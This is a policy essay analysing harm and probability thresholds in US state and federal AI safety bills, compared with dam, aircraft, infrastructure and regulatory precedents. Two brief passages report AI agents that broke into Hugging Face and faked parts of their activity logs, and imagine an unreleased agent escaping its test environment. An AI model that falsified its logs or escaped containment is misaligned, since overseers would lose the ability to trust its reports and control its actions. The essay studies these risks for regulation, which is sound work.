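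The test applies to "very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Independent verification organizations, licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would assess whether a developer's precautions achieve the acceptable level. An organization has to submit its methods and metrics to get a licence, so someone outside the developer would at least have to explain how to estimate the risk.

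Comparing benefits with risks permits a lot of danger when a model is very useful. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits a year and has the laboratory's 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, so the model passes easily. It would keep passing until the yearly chance of a million deaths reached 1 in 200.

HSE anticipated this problem. It noted that cost-benefit comparisons, which it classed as a "utility-based" criterion, set no upper bound on risk. Because it believed that society finds some risks unacceptable whatever the benefits, it combined these comparisons with a limit.

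The bill's definition also requires no further precautions once a model's benefits outweigh its risk. Suppose a $10 million filter would halve the risk in the example, preventing an expected $500 million of harm each year. The definition wouldn't require the filter, because the model's benefits already outweigh its risk without it. The British duty would require it, because an operator has to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

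The comparison is also lopsided because it counts all of a model's benefits but only its catastrophic risks. If a model contributed to ten accidents a year that killed 20 people each, the test would exclude all 200 deaths because no single accident killed more than 50 people.

The bill gives verifiers a reason to be careful. The Under Secretary must revoke an organization's licence if models it verified fail to reach the acceptable level, unless the organization had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. But outcomes rarely show that an estimate about a rare event was wrong. A model with a 1 in 200 yearly chance of catastrophe has about a 95% chance of running for ten years without one, so the Under Secretary would have to find bad estimates by checking the reasoning behind them.

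### An attempt to calculate expected harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to do the arithmetic for AI. They argue that thresholds for misuse, where a person uses an AI system to hurt others, should rest on expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

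They then estimate how much AI adds to the harm that would have happened anyway and adjust the result for who can use the model.

They applied the method to cyberattacks, using the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year and divided it among ten types of attack, from phishing to the compromise of national systems. For ransomware against large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, with each success costing $4 million, or $100 billion a year. They assumed AI would add 5,000 attempts, 60% of them successful, which would cost another $12 billion.

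Adding up all ten types gives $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model online.

| Who can use the model | Added expected harm a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with weights to download | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through an online service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through a service with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion |

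To bring harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under open online access. This is the most useful part of the method, because it turns "adequate safeguards" into a number that an auditor could try to check. But Anterola and colleagues chose their own illustrative values for attempts, success rates and the effect of safeguards, and they ignored AI's benefits for defenders. The only finding they firmly endorse is that harm from open access to such a model exceeds $1 billion a year, which holds even if cybercrime costs just $100 billion.

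Their $67.9 billion figure doesn't show that the model crosses California's $1 billion threshold. As they acknowledge, the statutory threshold applies to a single incident, while their figure is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Phishing, commodity malware, payment scams and ransomware against smaller firms account for 73% of it.

The paper's table allows a rough estimate of the statutory risk. Only two of the ten types, attacks on critical infrastructure and on national systems, cause more than $1 billion in harm on average. The figures imply that AI would add 0.0024 successful attacks on critical infrastructure and 0.00024 on national systems a year, so the yearly chance of an added attack of either kind is about 1 in 380. These attacks contribute only about $10 million of the $67.9 billion in expected harm. Regulators could therefore focus on scams if they use expected harm,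 but on sabotage of power or water systems if they use the probability of exceeding the threshold.

The 1 in 380 estimate is sensitive to assumptions about how damage varies between attacks. Anterola and colleagues also assume about 0.35 additional attacks a year on software suppliers, averaging $500 million each. If one in ten of those did more than $1 billion of damage, the yearly chance would rise to about 1 in 27. The averages alone are not enough to judge whether a one-in-ten share is realistic.

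Anterola and colleagues propose that extra safeguards start when a model first completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, not when expected harm reaches a certain level. Earlier models had never completed the attack, but GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The proposal also requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. Under the exact method they chose, a single success is enough to meet that condition, so it adds nothing. The trigger is practical because it is easy to check and would stay the same even if the dollar figures were completely revised. The harm calculation therefore gives a reason for having the trigger but doesn't determine where it is set.

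### How much the severity number matters

The spread in these estimates puts arguments over the exact severity line in perspective. Illinois's liability bill used 100 people and the frontier AI acts use 50. To see how much difference this makes, suppose that the chance of very large harms follows a power law:

P(X ≥ s) = C / s^α

C sets the overall level of risk, and the tail exponent α sets how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 multiplies the probability of exceeding it by 2^α. That probability doubles if α is 1, quadruples if α is 2, and rises by about 40% if α is 0.5.

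The estimates vary by more than that. The 90% confidence interval for the yearly cost of cybercrime runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, a factor of ten. Anterola and colleagues also found two success rates for attacks on large companies, 60% from the simulated network and 8.4% from multiplying the estimates for each stage. These differ by a factor of seven. Halving the severity line would not matter as much as the choice between those two rates unless the exponent were at least about 2.8.

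These spreads are for inputs to an estimate of cyber harm, and the exceedance probability has further uncertainties. Nobody knows the exponent for AI disasters. Still, the comparison supports the earlier point that the meaning of "material" matters more than modest changes to the number of people.

Much larger changes to the threshold would matter. OpenAI's 2025 figure of thousands of deaths is about 40 times the statutory one, so with an exponent of 1, a qualifying event is about 40 times more likely under the statutory threshold than under OpenAI's. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe, at least tens of thousands of times the statutory number.

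The power law also makes expected harm hard to estimate. With an exponent of 1, disasters that kill between 50 and 500 people contribute as much to expected deaths as those that kill between 5 million and 50 million. The total therefore depends heavily on how large a disaster the analyst includes, and nobody has data on the largest ones. An exceedance probability at 50 deaths avoids this problem, but it doesn't measure how far deaths exceed 50.

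### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

Many people would object that for new AI systems all these probabilities are guesses. If nothing like the feared event has ever happened, a figure such as 1 in 10,000 may only make a hunch look like a measurement, and a company that wants to release a model can choose a figure that suits it.

The objection is strongest for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues tried their method on them and concluded that they couldn't set a threshold. Sophisticated biological attacks in modern times are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often one succeeds from start to finish, and casualty figures are hypothetical. An analyst who misjudges how often ransomware works can correct the estimate from the next year's incidents, but can't do the same for an attack that has never happened.

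Tests can measure how much an AI model helps people with a specific task. In trials by Anthropic, people planning a biological protocol scored 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5. A developer could set a threshold for this ratio in advance, as Anthropic did at 2. But a higher score on a written protocol isn't the same as a higher chance of a successful attack. Even if a model did double that chance, the resulting probability would be unknown because the original one is.

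One response is to have a panel of experts estimate a range for each stage of an attack, then combine the ranges by computer. This shows where the experts disagree, for example on whether the main obstacle is obtaining materials or delivery. Anterola and colleagues favour the approach but admit that it can't check the estimates against real attacks. Their proposed biological threshold, which no one yet has the data to use, is also meant for much larger attacks than the statutes are, so it could miss some that would kill 60 people.

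HSE faced a version of this objection over nuclear power. It reported that many experts considered quantifying the risk too uncertain and too hard for the public to grasp, but answered that people ought to have an accurate account of the risks anyway. Its 2001 document gives more specific advice for cases where information is poor. Regulators should test how much their conclusions depend on their assumptions, compare a new hazard with similar older ones, and sometimes give more weight to how bad the consequences could be than to how likely they are. They should also expect established good practice to be followed, whatever the risk estimate. This advice is sound for chemical plants but less helpful for AI, where established good practice is only a few years old.

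Regulators could also replace the probability with something they can observe. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that requires no estimate of harm. It is crossed when progress on a set of benchmarks runs at least five times faster than its earlier trend for three months. The figure for Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times. Some rules for dams avoid estimating probability by classifying a dam according to what its failure would do, however unlikely the failure is. That works less well for frontier AI, because almost every frontier model could contribute to a catastrophe in some imaginable scenario.

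The objection is right that a single figure would be misleading, but a developer who releases a model without giving one has still judged the chance of catastrophe to be low enough, even if nobody wrote down what "low enough" meant. A rough range will often do, because p may lie well above or below all of it.

Cases are difficult when p falls inside the range. Suppose evaluators agree that the yearly chance lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and p is 1 in 10,000. The developer must take precautions if it has to show that the risk is below p, but it can go ahead if the regulator has to show that the risk is above p. With ranges this wide, the burden of proof could easily decide more cases than the exact value of p, and the three state acts don't assign that burden for this question.

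## Older laws that impose duties on predicted harm

Some older laws also apply severity thresholds before any harm occurs. For decades, governments have used them to decide how closely to inspect a dam, whether to approve an aircraft design, which infrastructure to protect and which new regulations to review more fully. The AI acts are therefore less unusual than they look, but each of the older systems requires that someone can forecast the harm.

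| | Severity line | Who makes the forecast | Role of probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US dams | Failure would probably kill at least one person | The regulator, usually with an engineer's study | The chance of failure doesn't count | More inspection, stricter design, emergency plans |
| Large aircraft | A failure would kill several people | The manufacturer, checked by the regulator | Must be about 1 in a billion per flight hour or less | Redesign, or no approval |
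| Czech infrastructure, until July 2026 | Over 250 deaths, or one of several alternatives | Government ministries | None | A crisis plan |
| US regulations | An effect of $100 million a year | The agency writing the rule, checked by the White House | Part of estimating the effect | A fuller analysis of costs and benefits |

### Dams

American regulators rate each dam's hazard potential as low, significant or high. The common definitions come from the *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* (1998), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued for federal and state regulators. A dam has high hazard potential if its failure or misoperation would probably kill somebody. The country had about 16,745 such dams in 2025, according to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *Roadmap to Reducing Dam Safety Risks*.

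The class has nothing to do with how likely the dam is to fail, as the state guide Hawaii DLNR's *Hazard Potential* stresses. If people can only die when the dam fails, the yearly chance of harm at or above the severity line is

P(X ≥ s) = P(failure) × P(X ≥ s, given failure)

Dam classification sets s at one death and depends only on the second factor, the chance of a death if the dam fails. For example, a sound dam above a town might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each year and a 90% chance of killing somebody if it does. A crumbling dam above farmland might have a 1 in 50 chance of failing each year and a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing somebody if it does. Only the dam above the town is high hazard, although the one above farmland is about twice as likely to kill somebody in a given year.

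To predict the deaths, an engineer assumes that the dam has already failed and calculates where the water would go. The first step is to estimate the peak flow through the breach. For earth dams, engineers often use a formula that David Froehlich fitted to records of past failures in 1995:

Q = 0.607 × V^0.295 × h^1.24

Q is the peak flow in cubic metres per second, V is the volume of water that escapes in cubic metres, and h is the depth of water above the bottom of the breach in metres. A dam that releases a million cubic metres from a depth of 10 metres has a peak flow of about 620 cubic metres per second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool every four seconds.

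A computer model then simulates the flow of water down the valley. It uses maps of ground elevation to divide the land into small cells and calculates how much water passes from each cell to the next. It gives the water's depth, speed and arrival time at every house and road. If two metres of fast water would reach an occupied house 20 minutes after the breach, death is probable. Engineers usually run the model for a failure in dry weather and again for a failure during a flood. In the flood run they count only the harm the failure adds, because some houses would have been under water anyway.

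Froehlich's formula can easily be off by a factor of two, but that rarely matters for a house directly below the dam, because half the predicted flow would still wreck it. The low severity threshold also makes it easier for competent engineers to agree. If 80 people live in the path of the flood, a failure at night without warning would almost certainly kill at least one of them. Engineers might well disagree about whether it would kill more than 50, because that depends on how many people wake up and reach higher ground.

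The Bureau of Reclamation's older manual, *ACER TM 11*, treats almost all large dams as obviously high hazard but warns that small ones often need detailed analysis and judgement. It also notes that someone can imagine a fatal situation for any dam, however remote. The definition therefore requires that failure would *probably* kill somebody, so a lone hiker who might be passing doesn't make a dam high hazard.

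FEMA left each regulator to decide what each hazard class requires. High-hazard dams commonly need more frequent inspections, an emergency plan and a spillway that can pass a larger flood. The classification alone doesn't force a dam to close. Regulators consider the probability of failure later, for example when an inspector finds a crack and they have to decide how urgently the owner must fix it. FERC's *Risk Management* (2020), the federal energy regulator's guidance on this stage, covers "risk-informed decision making", which considers the likelihood of failure as well as its consequences.

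A dam's class can also rise because people build houses downstream, even if the dam itself hasn't changed. Dam engineers call this "hazard creep," and ASDSO gives Equalizer Dam as an example. The owner then faces stricter duties because the duties depend on who would get hurt, though this may seem unfair when someone else built the houses.

### Aircraft

Aircraft certification uses both severity and probability. Engineers start with failure conditions, which are harmful states of the aircraft, such as the loss of all steering, regardless of which faults cause them. According to the training firm Sassofia (2023), a failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane.

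A catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft must be "extremely improbable". Sassofia (2024) gives the European upper limit as an average of 1 in a billion per flight hour. The usual limits are higher for less severe conditions, at 1 in 10 million for "hazardous" ones, one step below catastrophic, and 1 in 100,000 for "major" ones. These limits resemble the ones safety engineers draw on F-N curves, except that the permitted probability falls in steps as severity rises.

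According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators wanted fewer than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours, and they assumed that a typical large aircraft had 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Dividing the risk equally among them gives the limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour for each condition. The 100 is a round guess, and it matters because the limit applies to each condition separately. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would comply and still have ten times the intended accident rate.

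Sassofia (2024) defines "extremely improbable" as not expected to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type. If 2,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, a condition at the numeric limit has about a 1 in 9 chance of ever occurring.

Test flights can't confirm a figure this small, because one aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. Manufacturers instead measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results. Suppose an aircraft can steer with either of two systems, and each fails once in 50,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 2.5 billion, which is within the limit. But if one failure in every 1,000 has a cause that disables both systems, such as a fire near shared cables, the chance rises to about 1 in 50 million, or 20 times the limit.

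Such calculations can miss a shared cause of failure, so the European rules also require designers to assume that any single part may fail, however reliable, and to show that the result would not be catastrophic. This requirement depends only on severity. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, includes a section on justifying assumptions and data sources.

Assumptions can also put a failure in the wrong class. In its safety assessment for the 737 MAX, Boeing rated an unwanted activation of a flight-control program as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognize and correct the problem within seconds. In 2018 and 2019, the program repeatedly forced down the noses of two aircraft, and 346 people died in the crashes. A more precise probability estimate would not have helped much, since engineers had applied the wrong limit.

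### Critical infrastructure

The older rules most similar to the AI acts' threshold of 50 people or $1 billion are European criteria for infrastructure. A Czech order from 2010 and a Dutch policy from 2015 both set criteria for predicted deaths and injuries and for predicted economic loss, and meeting any one of the impact criteria was enough.

| Predicted effect of failure | Czech criteria, 2010 | Dutch category B, 2015 | Dutch category A, 2015 |
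|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | Over 250 dead, or over 2,500 in hospital for more than 24 hours | Over 1,000 dead, seriously injured or chronically ill | Over 10,000 |
| Money | Over 0.5% of GDP | About €5 billion in damage, or a 1% fall in real income | About €50 billion, or a 5% fall |
| Daily life | Serious disruption for over 125,000 people | Emotional or basic survival problems for over 100,000 people | The same for over 1 million people |
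| Spread | No criterion | No criterion | At least two other sectors fail |

The Czech figures come from an English translation, the Czech government's *Criteria for the Identification of a Critical Infrastructure Element* (2010). It uses "casualties" where the original, *Nařízení vlády o kritériích pro určení prvku kritické infrastruktury* (2010), uses "dead", so a reader of the English version could wrongly count the injured toward the threshold of 250. The economic threshold was linked to GDP, which kept inflation from reducing its real value, whereas inflation has reduced the real value of the $5 million threshold for American terrorism insurance.

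The order also gave technical criteria for each sector, such as 500 megawatts for a power station. These helped because a ministry can look up a station's capacity, whereas the number of deaths in a blackout depends on the weather, the length of the outage and whether hospital generators start.

The Dutch figures come from *State of the National Safety and Security Strategy* (2015), a letter to parliament from the Ministry of Security and Justice. Officials and companies scored the consequences of a process breaking down. They put the national electricity grid and nuclear material in category A, and regional electricity distribution and air traffic control in category B. For roads and railways, an outside bureau worked from extreme scenarios, according to a letter from the infrastructure minister, Van Nieuwenhuizen Wijbenga.

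A student thesis by Nas criticizes the Dutch method as qualitative and subjective. The criticism seems fair, but the two categories are a factor of ten apart, so a rough estimate was often good enough. Experts whose predictions range from 15,000 to 60,000 victims can choose category A without agreeing on a number.

The Dutch designation mainly affected the government's priorities. Critical processes got a place in the national crisis structures and attention from the national cybersecurity centre, and certain jobs could require security screening. The government could tolerate some mistakes because a company wrongly placed in category A kept its right to operate.

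The US Department of Homeland Security built a list of nationally important assets in a similar way, using predicted deaths, economic losses, evacuations and damage to national security. The list mostly guided grants and voluntary security assessments. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that most of the officials and infrastructure representatives it interviewed doubted the list was useful. One complaint was that it didn't reflect cyberattacks.

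### What replaced the European criteria

In 2022 the European Union adopted a directive on critical entities, the organizations that provide essential services. According to the Czech government's *Introduction of the Critical Infrastructure Act*, the directive shifted the focus from individual facilities to their operators, who must identify which of their facilities matter most.

The Czech Republic dropped the line of 250 deaths in July 2026. The new regulation, the Czech government's *Nařízení vlády o základních službách a kritériích významnosti* (2026), mostly uses capacity and customer numbers. It covers, for example:

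- power producers with at least 400 megawatts of capacity
- electricity distributors with at least 90,000 connections and a direct link to the national grid
- mobile operators with at least 350,000 active SIM cards
- public water systems that supply at least 100,000 people

These are coverage thresholds, much like the 10^26 computing operations in the AI acts. They are somewhat less accurate, since 89,000 connections in a freezing mountain region may matter more than 91,000 in a mild one. But a company can usually tell whether it qualifies without considering a hypothetical disaster.

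A few thresholds still depend on predicted harm. A hospital can qualify if disrupting it would affect more than 50,000 residents, and a cloud provider can if its failure could interfere with the lives of 125,000 people, the same number as in the 2010 order.

A provider must send its details to the responsible ministry or agency within three months of starting the service, or within one month if an authority asks. That body checks the details, and the Interior Ministry decides whether to classify the provider as a critical infrastructure entity, according to the fire and rescue service's guide, *Metodika k zařazení poskytovatele základní služby mezi subjekty kritické infrastruktury* (HZS ČR, 2026). Knowingly refusing to provide the information can cost up to 25 million crowns or 0.3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher.

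After designation, the company has nine months to assess its risks and ten months to write a resilience plan, appoint a manager for critical infrastructure and start reporting incidents. Under a separate decree in the official gazette, Sbírka zákonů (2026), the company assesses each threat by scoring its likelihood and impact and multiplying the two scores. It then sorts the results into acceptable, conditionally acceptable and unacceptable risks.

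The new Dutch law, Staatsblad's *Wet weerbaarheid kritieke entiteiten* (2026), contains no casualty figure. A minister designates an entity as critical if an incident would have significant disruptive effects. The minister first considers six factors, including the number of users, the entity's market share and the available alternatives. The minister must also consider the government's risk assessment for the sector, and the law defines risk as a combination of size and likelihood. Ministers can add more specific criteria.

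The accompanying decree, Staatsblad's *Besluit weerbaarheid kritieke entiteiten* (2026), brought the law into force on August 15, 2026. It imposes much firmer duties than the 2015 designation did, such as security zones, access controls and crisis plans that the entity must practise. Banks, financial market infrastructure and digital infrastructure are exempt from these duties.

Both governments had to carry out a new directive, so failed forecasting may not be why they dropped their death-toll thresholds. But both chose criteria that require less guesswork about deaths, and designation now brings enforceable duties.

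### The $100 million line for US regulations

Since 1993, Executive Order 12866 has required federal agencies to do a fuller analysis of any rule that is likely to have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. The agency must estimate the costs and benefits of the rule and of reasonable alternatives. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, reviews the analysis.

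President Biden raised the threshold from $100 million to $200 million in April 2023 (Crews 2026, *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*), and President Trump revoked the change on January 20, 2025 (Ballotpedia, *Significant rule*). OIRA's list of pending rules for July 19, 2026 again uses $100 million (*Executive Order Submissions Under Review*, 2026). Because of inflation, $100 million is now worth less than half of what it was in 1993, so the threshold covers much smaller rules than it did then.

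The threshold now also applies to most independent agencies, which used to be exempt. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) requires them to submit their regulatory actions at every stage so that OIRA can decide which are significant.

The effect can be good or bad. Crews counts 243 rules in the latest pipeline with effects of at least $100 million a year, and many of them remove regulation. A rule with a smaller forecast effect can still qualify for review if it would materially harm jobs, public health, the environment or certain other interests.

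Economists usually account for probability by averaging over the possible outcomes. A rule with a 5% chance of costing $1 billion a year, and otherwise no effect, would have an expected cost of $50 million a year. This makes a separate probability p unnecessary, but the average doesn't show that the rule might cost $1 billion a year.

These forecasts are often wrong, and an agency that wants to avoid extra work has a reason to forecast $95 million, just below the threshold. But errors usually do little harm. If an agency predicts $120 million and the true effect is $60 million, the agency has written a longer analysis than the rule needed.

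### When severity alone is enough

The four cases suggest that a threshold based only on severity can work before any harm occurs if it sorts things into classes with graded duties and if people broadly accept a method for predicting the consequences. The high-hazard class for dams meets both conditions. Dams in that class get more inspection, which is how the regulator finds out whether they are likely to fail.

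Regulators couldn't decide whether to approve an aircraft based on severity alone. Any large aircraft can crash and kill everyone on board, so a rule against designs capable of catastrophe would ground them all. Regulators also need the probability of a catastrophe because refusing approval is a drastic step.

This standard makes the AI acts' failure to specify a probability easier to defend. Their main duties are to write, publish and follow a plan, which is closer to requiring an emergency plan for a dam than to refusing a certificate. The second condition is harder for the acts to meet, because it requires an accepted way to estimate from a model's abilities how many people it might harm.

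### Is there a flood model for AI?

Dam engineers avoid estimating the hardest probabilities by assuming that the dam has already failed. AI evaluators could likewise assume that a thief has copied a model's weights or that users have got past its filters, and then ask what the model could help somebody do. Company frameworks already work roughly this way when they tie safeguards to a dangerous ability. Evaluators can measure something definite with tests such as the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which Anterola and colleagues proposed as a trigger.

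For cyberattacks, evaluators can use large past losses as a comparison. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage worldwide, according to a White House estimate. If a model can carry out most of the steps of such an attack without help, an evaluator has good reason to put it in a class where billion-dollar harm is plausible.

Imprecision also doesn't rule out a severity threshold. Older laws rely on flood forecasts that can be off by a factor of two, and on aircraft safety calculations that nobody has checked by observing a billion flight hours. It also matters little if nearly every frontier model ends up in the top class. Nearly every large dam does, and as a result they are all inspected. Inspecting every frontier model would be affordable because there are so few developers, although a coverage threshold would then sort the models as well as a severity threshold.

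The comparison is weaker for forecasts of actual deaths. Water runs downhill regardless of what people want, but most AI catastrophes would depend on people's decisions. An attacker can choose the most crowded target, and defenders can fix the weakness before the attack. Even an evaluator who knows exactly what a model can do doesn't know who will use it or what they will try.

Two evaluators considering the same AI model without safeguards might predict anything from no deaths to a million, a much wider disagreement than between engineers who model the same dam and differ over whether the flood would reach 40 houses or 60. There is no record of past AI disasters to settle the evaluators' disagreement, which is widest for biological weapons.

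Aviation is a weaker precedent for AI than its precise numbers make it seem. Its safety assessments cover external events such as bird strikes and lightning but exclude sabotage, whereas misuse is one of the main dangers from AI. To control software errors, aviation regulators normally require stricter development and checking as the possible consequences get worse, rather than a probability that the software contains an error. Sassofia notes that regulators have extended these qualitative controls to whole aircraft functions as systems have become more integrated. Aviation engineers don't assign a failure rate to flight-control software that people wrote line by line, so AI developers would struggle to justify one for a model that learned its behaviour in training.

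Testing is also harder for AI models than for dams, because AI agents can falsify the evidence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face faked parts of their activity logs. Hazard creep can also occur with AI models, since an old model may become more dangerous when somebody connects it to better tools.

The comparison therefore supports classifying models by their tested abilities, especially for cyberattacks, much better than it supports a forecast that harm will stay below 51 people. A dam's owner doesn't write the definition of "high hazard", but under the state AI acts each large developer chooses the capability thresholds for its own models. Even without better forecasts, a regulator could follow dam regulation and set common classes and the tests for them, as long as it updated the tests often enough to keep up with the models.

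## Lines that let a government stop a model

The harshest consequence a legislature can attach to a severity line is a ban on the activity. Lawmakers have tried this for AI in two ways. A statute can forbid developers from releasing a model that is too dangerous, and initially leave them to judge whether their own model is too dangerous. Or it can let an official or a court issue a stop order, which suspends or restricts the development, release or use of a particular model.

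### Two state bans that never took effect

California's Senate Bill 1047, the forerunner of SB 53, would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes a model committed with little human oversight. The bill did not define "mass casualties" with a number, so only the dollar threshold was exact.

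Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not wait for a disaster before acting. His main objection was to which models the bill covered. It applied to models that were very large and expensive to train, whatever people used them for, and he argued that this could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report emphasized transparency, and SB 53 followed it in 2025 without the ban.

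That history is a little odd, because SB 53 also selects models by computing power. The feature Newsom criticized survived, and the ban didn't.

The New York State Senate's early text of the RAISE Act had a similar ban with a more precise line. It barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical ...". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime committed by a model acting largely on its own. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, development, evaluation and legal compliance, so the ban would also have applied to a company that used a dangerous model only in-house for ordinary business tasks.

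The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction and a penalty of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. The Attorney General would probably have enforced the ban mostly after release, because the developer would have had to keep its test results but not send them to the state before deploying the model.

Neither bill gave a probability. In American negligence law, courts often judge whether conduct is "unreasonable" by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 1,000 people. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $1 million. Releasing the model without a $300,000 filter that would remove most of the risk looks unreasonable. If no cheap precaution is left and the model is worth $500 million to its users, releasing it may well be reasonable. A release with the same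 1 in 10,000 risk can be banned or allowed, depending on what else the developer could have done. This test is harder to predict than a fixed probability threshold, but it covers a developer that skips a cheap filter.

New York dropped its ban when it replaced much of the act with California's wording. Governor Hochul's office presented the result as a shared benchmark for two leading technology states. That explains why New York copied California, but it isn't an argument against the ban.

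### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act bill

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026 with five cosponsors. The bill is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 8 takes the second approach and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would apply to every developer above the computing threshold, including one with no revenue.

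An order could be much narrower than a shutdown. It could apply only to certain users, purposes or means of access, or only while a particular safeguard is missing. For example, the Secretary could stop a company from answering unvetted customers' laboratory questions about dangerous pathogens and leave everything else running.

The Secretary first issues a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. Before doing so, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to allow it. A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must also include a technical assessment that applies them. Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to publish them.

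The text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets a deadline for most steps, and together they give this timetable for a developer that contests an order as late as it can:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order |
| 3 | Congress receives a copy |
| 10 | The developer applies for a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary decides, after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
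| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer can speed this up by applying on the first day. The decision is then due by day 31, and the provisional order ends seven days later, on day 38 at the latest.

The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in effect, and can't issue a second provisional order on essentially the same facts. If the provisional order expires first, the model can go back online even if everyone still thinks it is dangerous. The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time. An order must end early if it is no longer needed.

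At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and has the burden of proving that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but federal contracting rules use it as the standard for suspending a contractor. There it means enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened. If courts borrowed that meaning, the Secretary would not have to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not. Requiring that would be absurd for risks of 1 in 1,000. But the contracting rule concerns something a contractor has already done, and it isn't clear what would count as a reasonable belief about a small probability.

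The Secretary, who issues the order, also decides the complaint about it or appoints the hearing officer. Courts can't review a provisional order until a final one exists, except for claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A company could therefore lose the use of its main product for 45 days before any judge considered whether the Secretary had the facts right.

A similar power exists in mining law. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors halt a dangerous mine immediately, with a hearing afterwards. Still, 40 days is a long wait for a decision in an emergency procedure.

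Challenges to a final order go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days of the lawsuit. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The judge can set it aside only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, so an estimate the judge disagrees with can stand if the Secretary reasoned properly. Courts tend to defer to agencies especially on scientific predictions, but since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) they no longer defer to them on what an ambiguous law means. A judge would probably accept a well-explained estimate of the danger from a model but would decide independently what "imminent" means.

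Disobeying an order could cost a company $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Disobeying for 45 days could therefore cost $450 million, which a company earning $50 million a day from the model could afford. Willful violations could also lead to up to ten years in prison, which executives would presumably take more seriously.

### What makes a catastrophic risk imminent?

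Almost everything in section 8 depends on the definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of harm above the severity line.

"Present or impending" describes the risk, not the harm. A risk is present as soon as the dangerous model is available, even if the attack might come in ten years or never. On this literal reading, "imminent" adds almost nothing. A developer that admits in its risk assessment that a released model poses a foreseeable and material catastrophic risk has more or less admitted that the Secretary may suspend the model.

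A judge could instead decide that Congress included "imminent" for a reason and require signs that the harm itself is close. The same evidence leads to quite different answers under the two readings.

| Evidence | If the risk must exist now | If the harm must be close |
|---|---|---|
| Tests show that a released model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and users easily get past its filters | Probably enough | Probably not enough unless somebody seems to be trying |
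| An unreleased agent has escaped its test environment and is still running on outside computers | Enough if it could plausibly do harm on that scale | Depends on what the agent is doing |
| Police find a group using a model to prepare an attack on a city's water supply | Enough | Enough |

The choice of time period also changes the probability. Suppose a released model has a steady 1 in 100 chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe. The chance of this happening during a 45-day provisional order is about 1 in 810. A Secretary who uses the yearly figure can therefore make the same danger look about eight times as likely.

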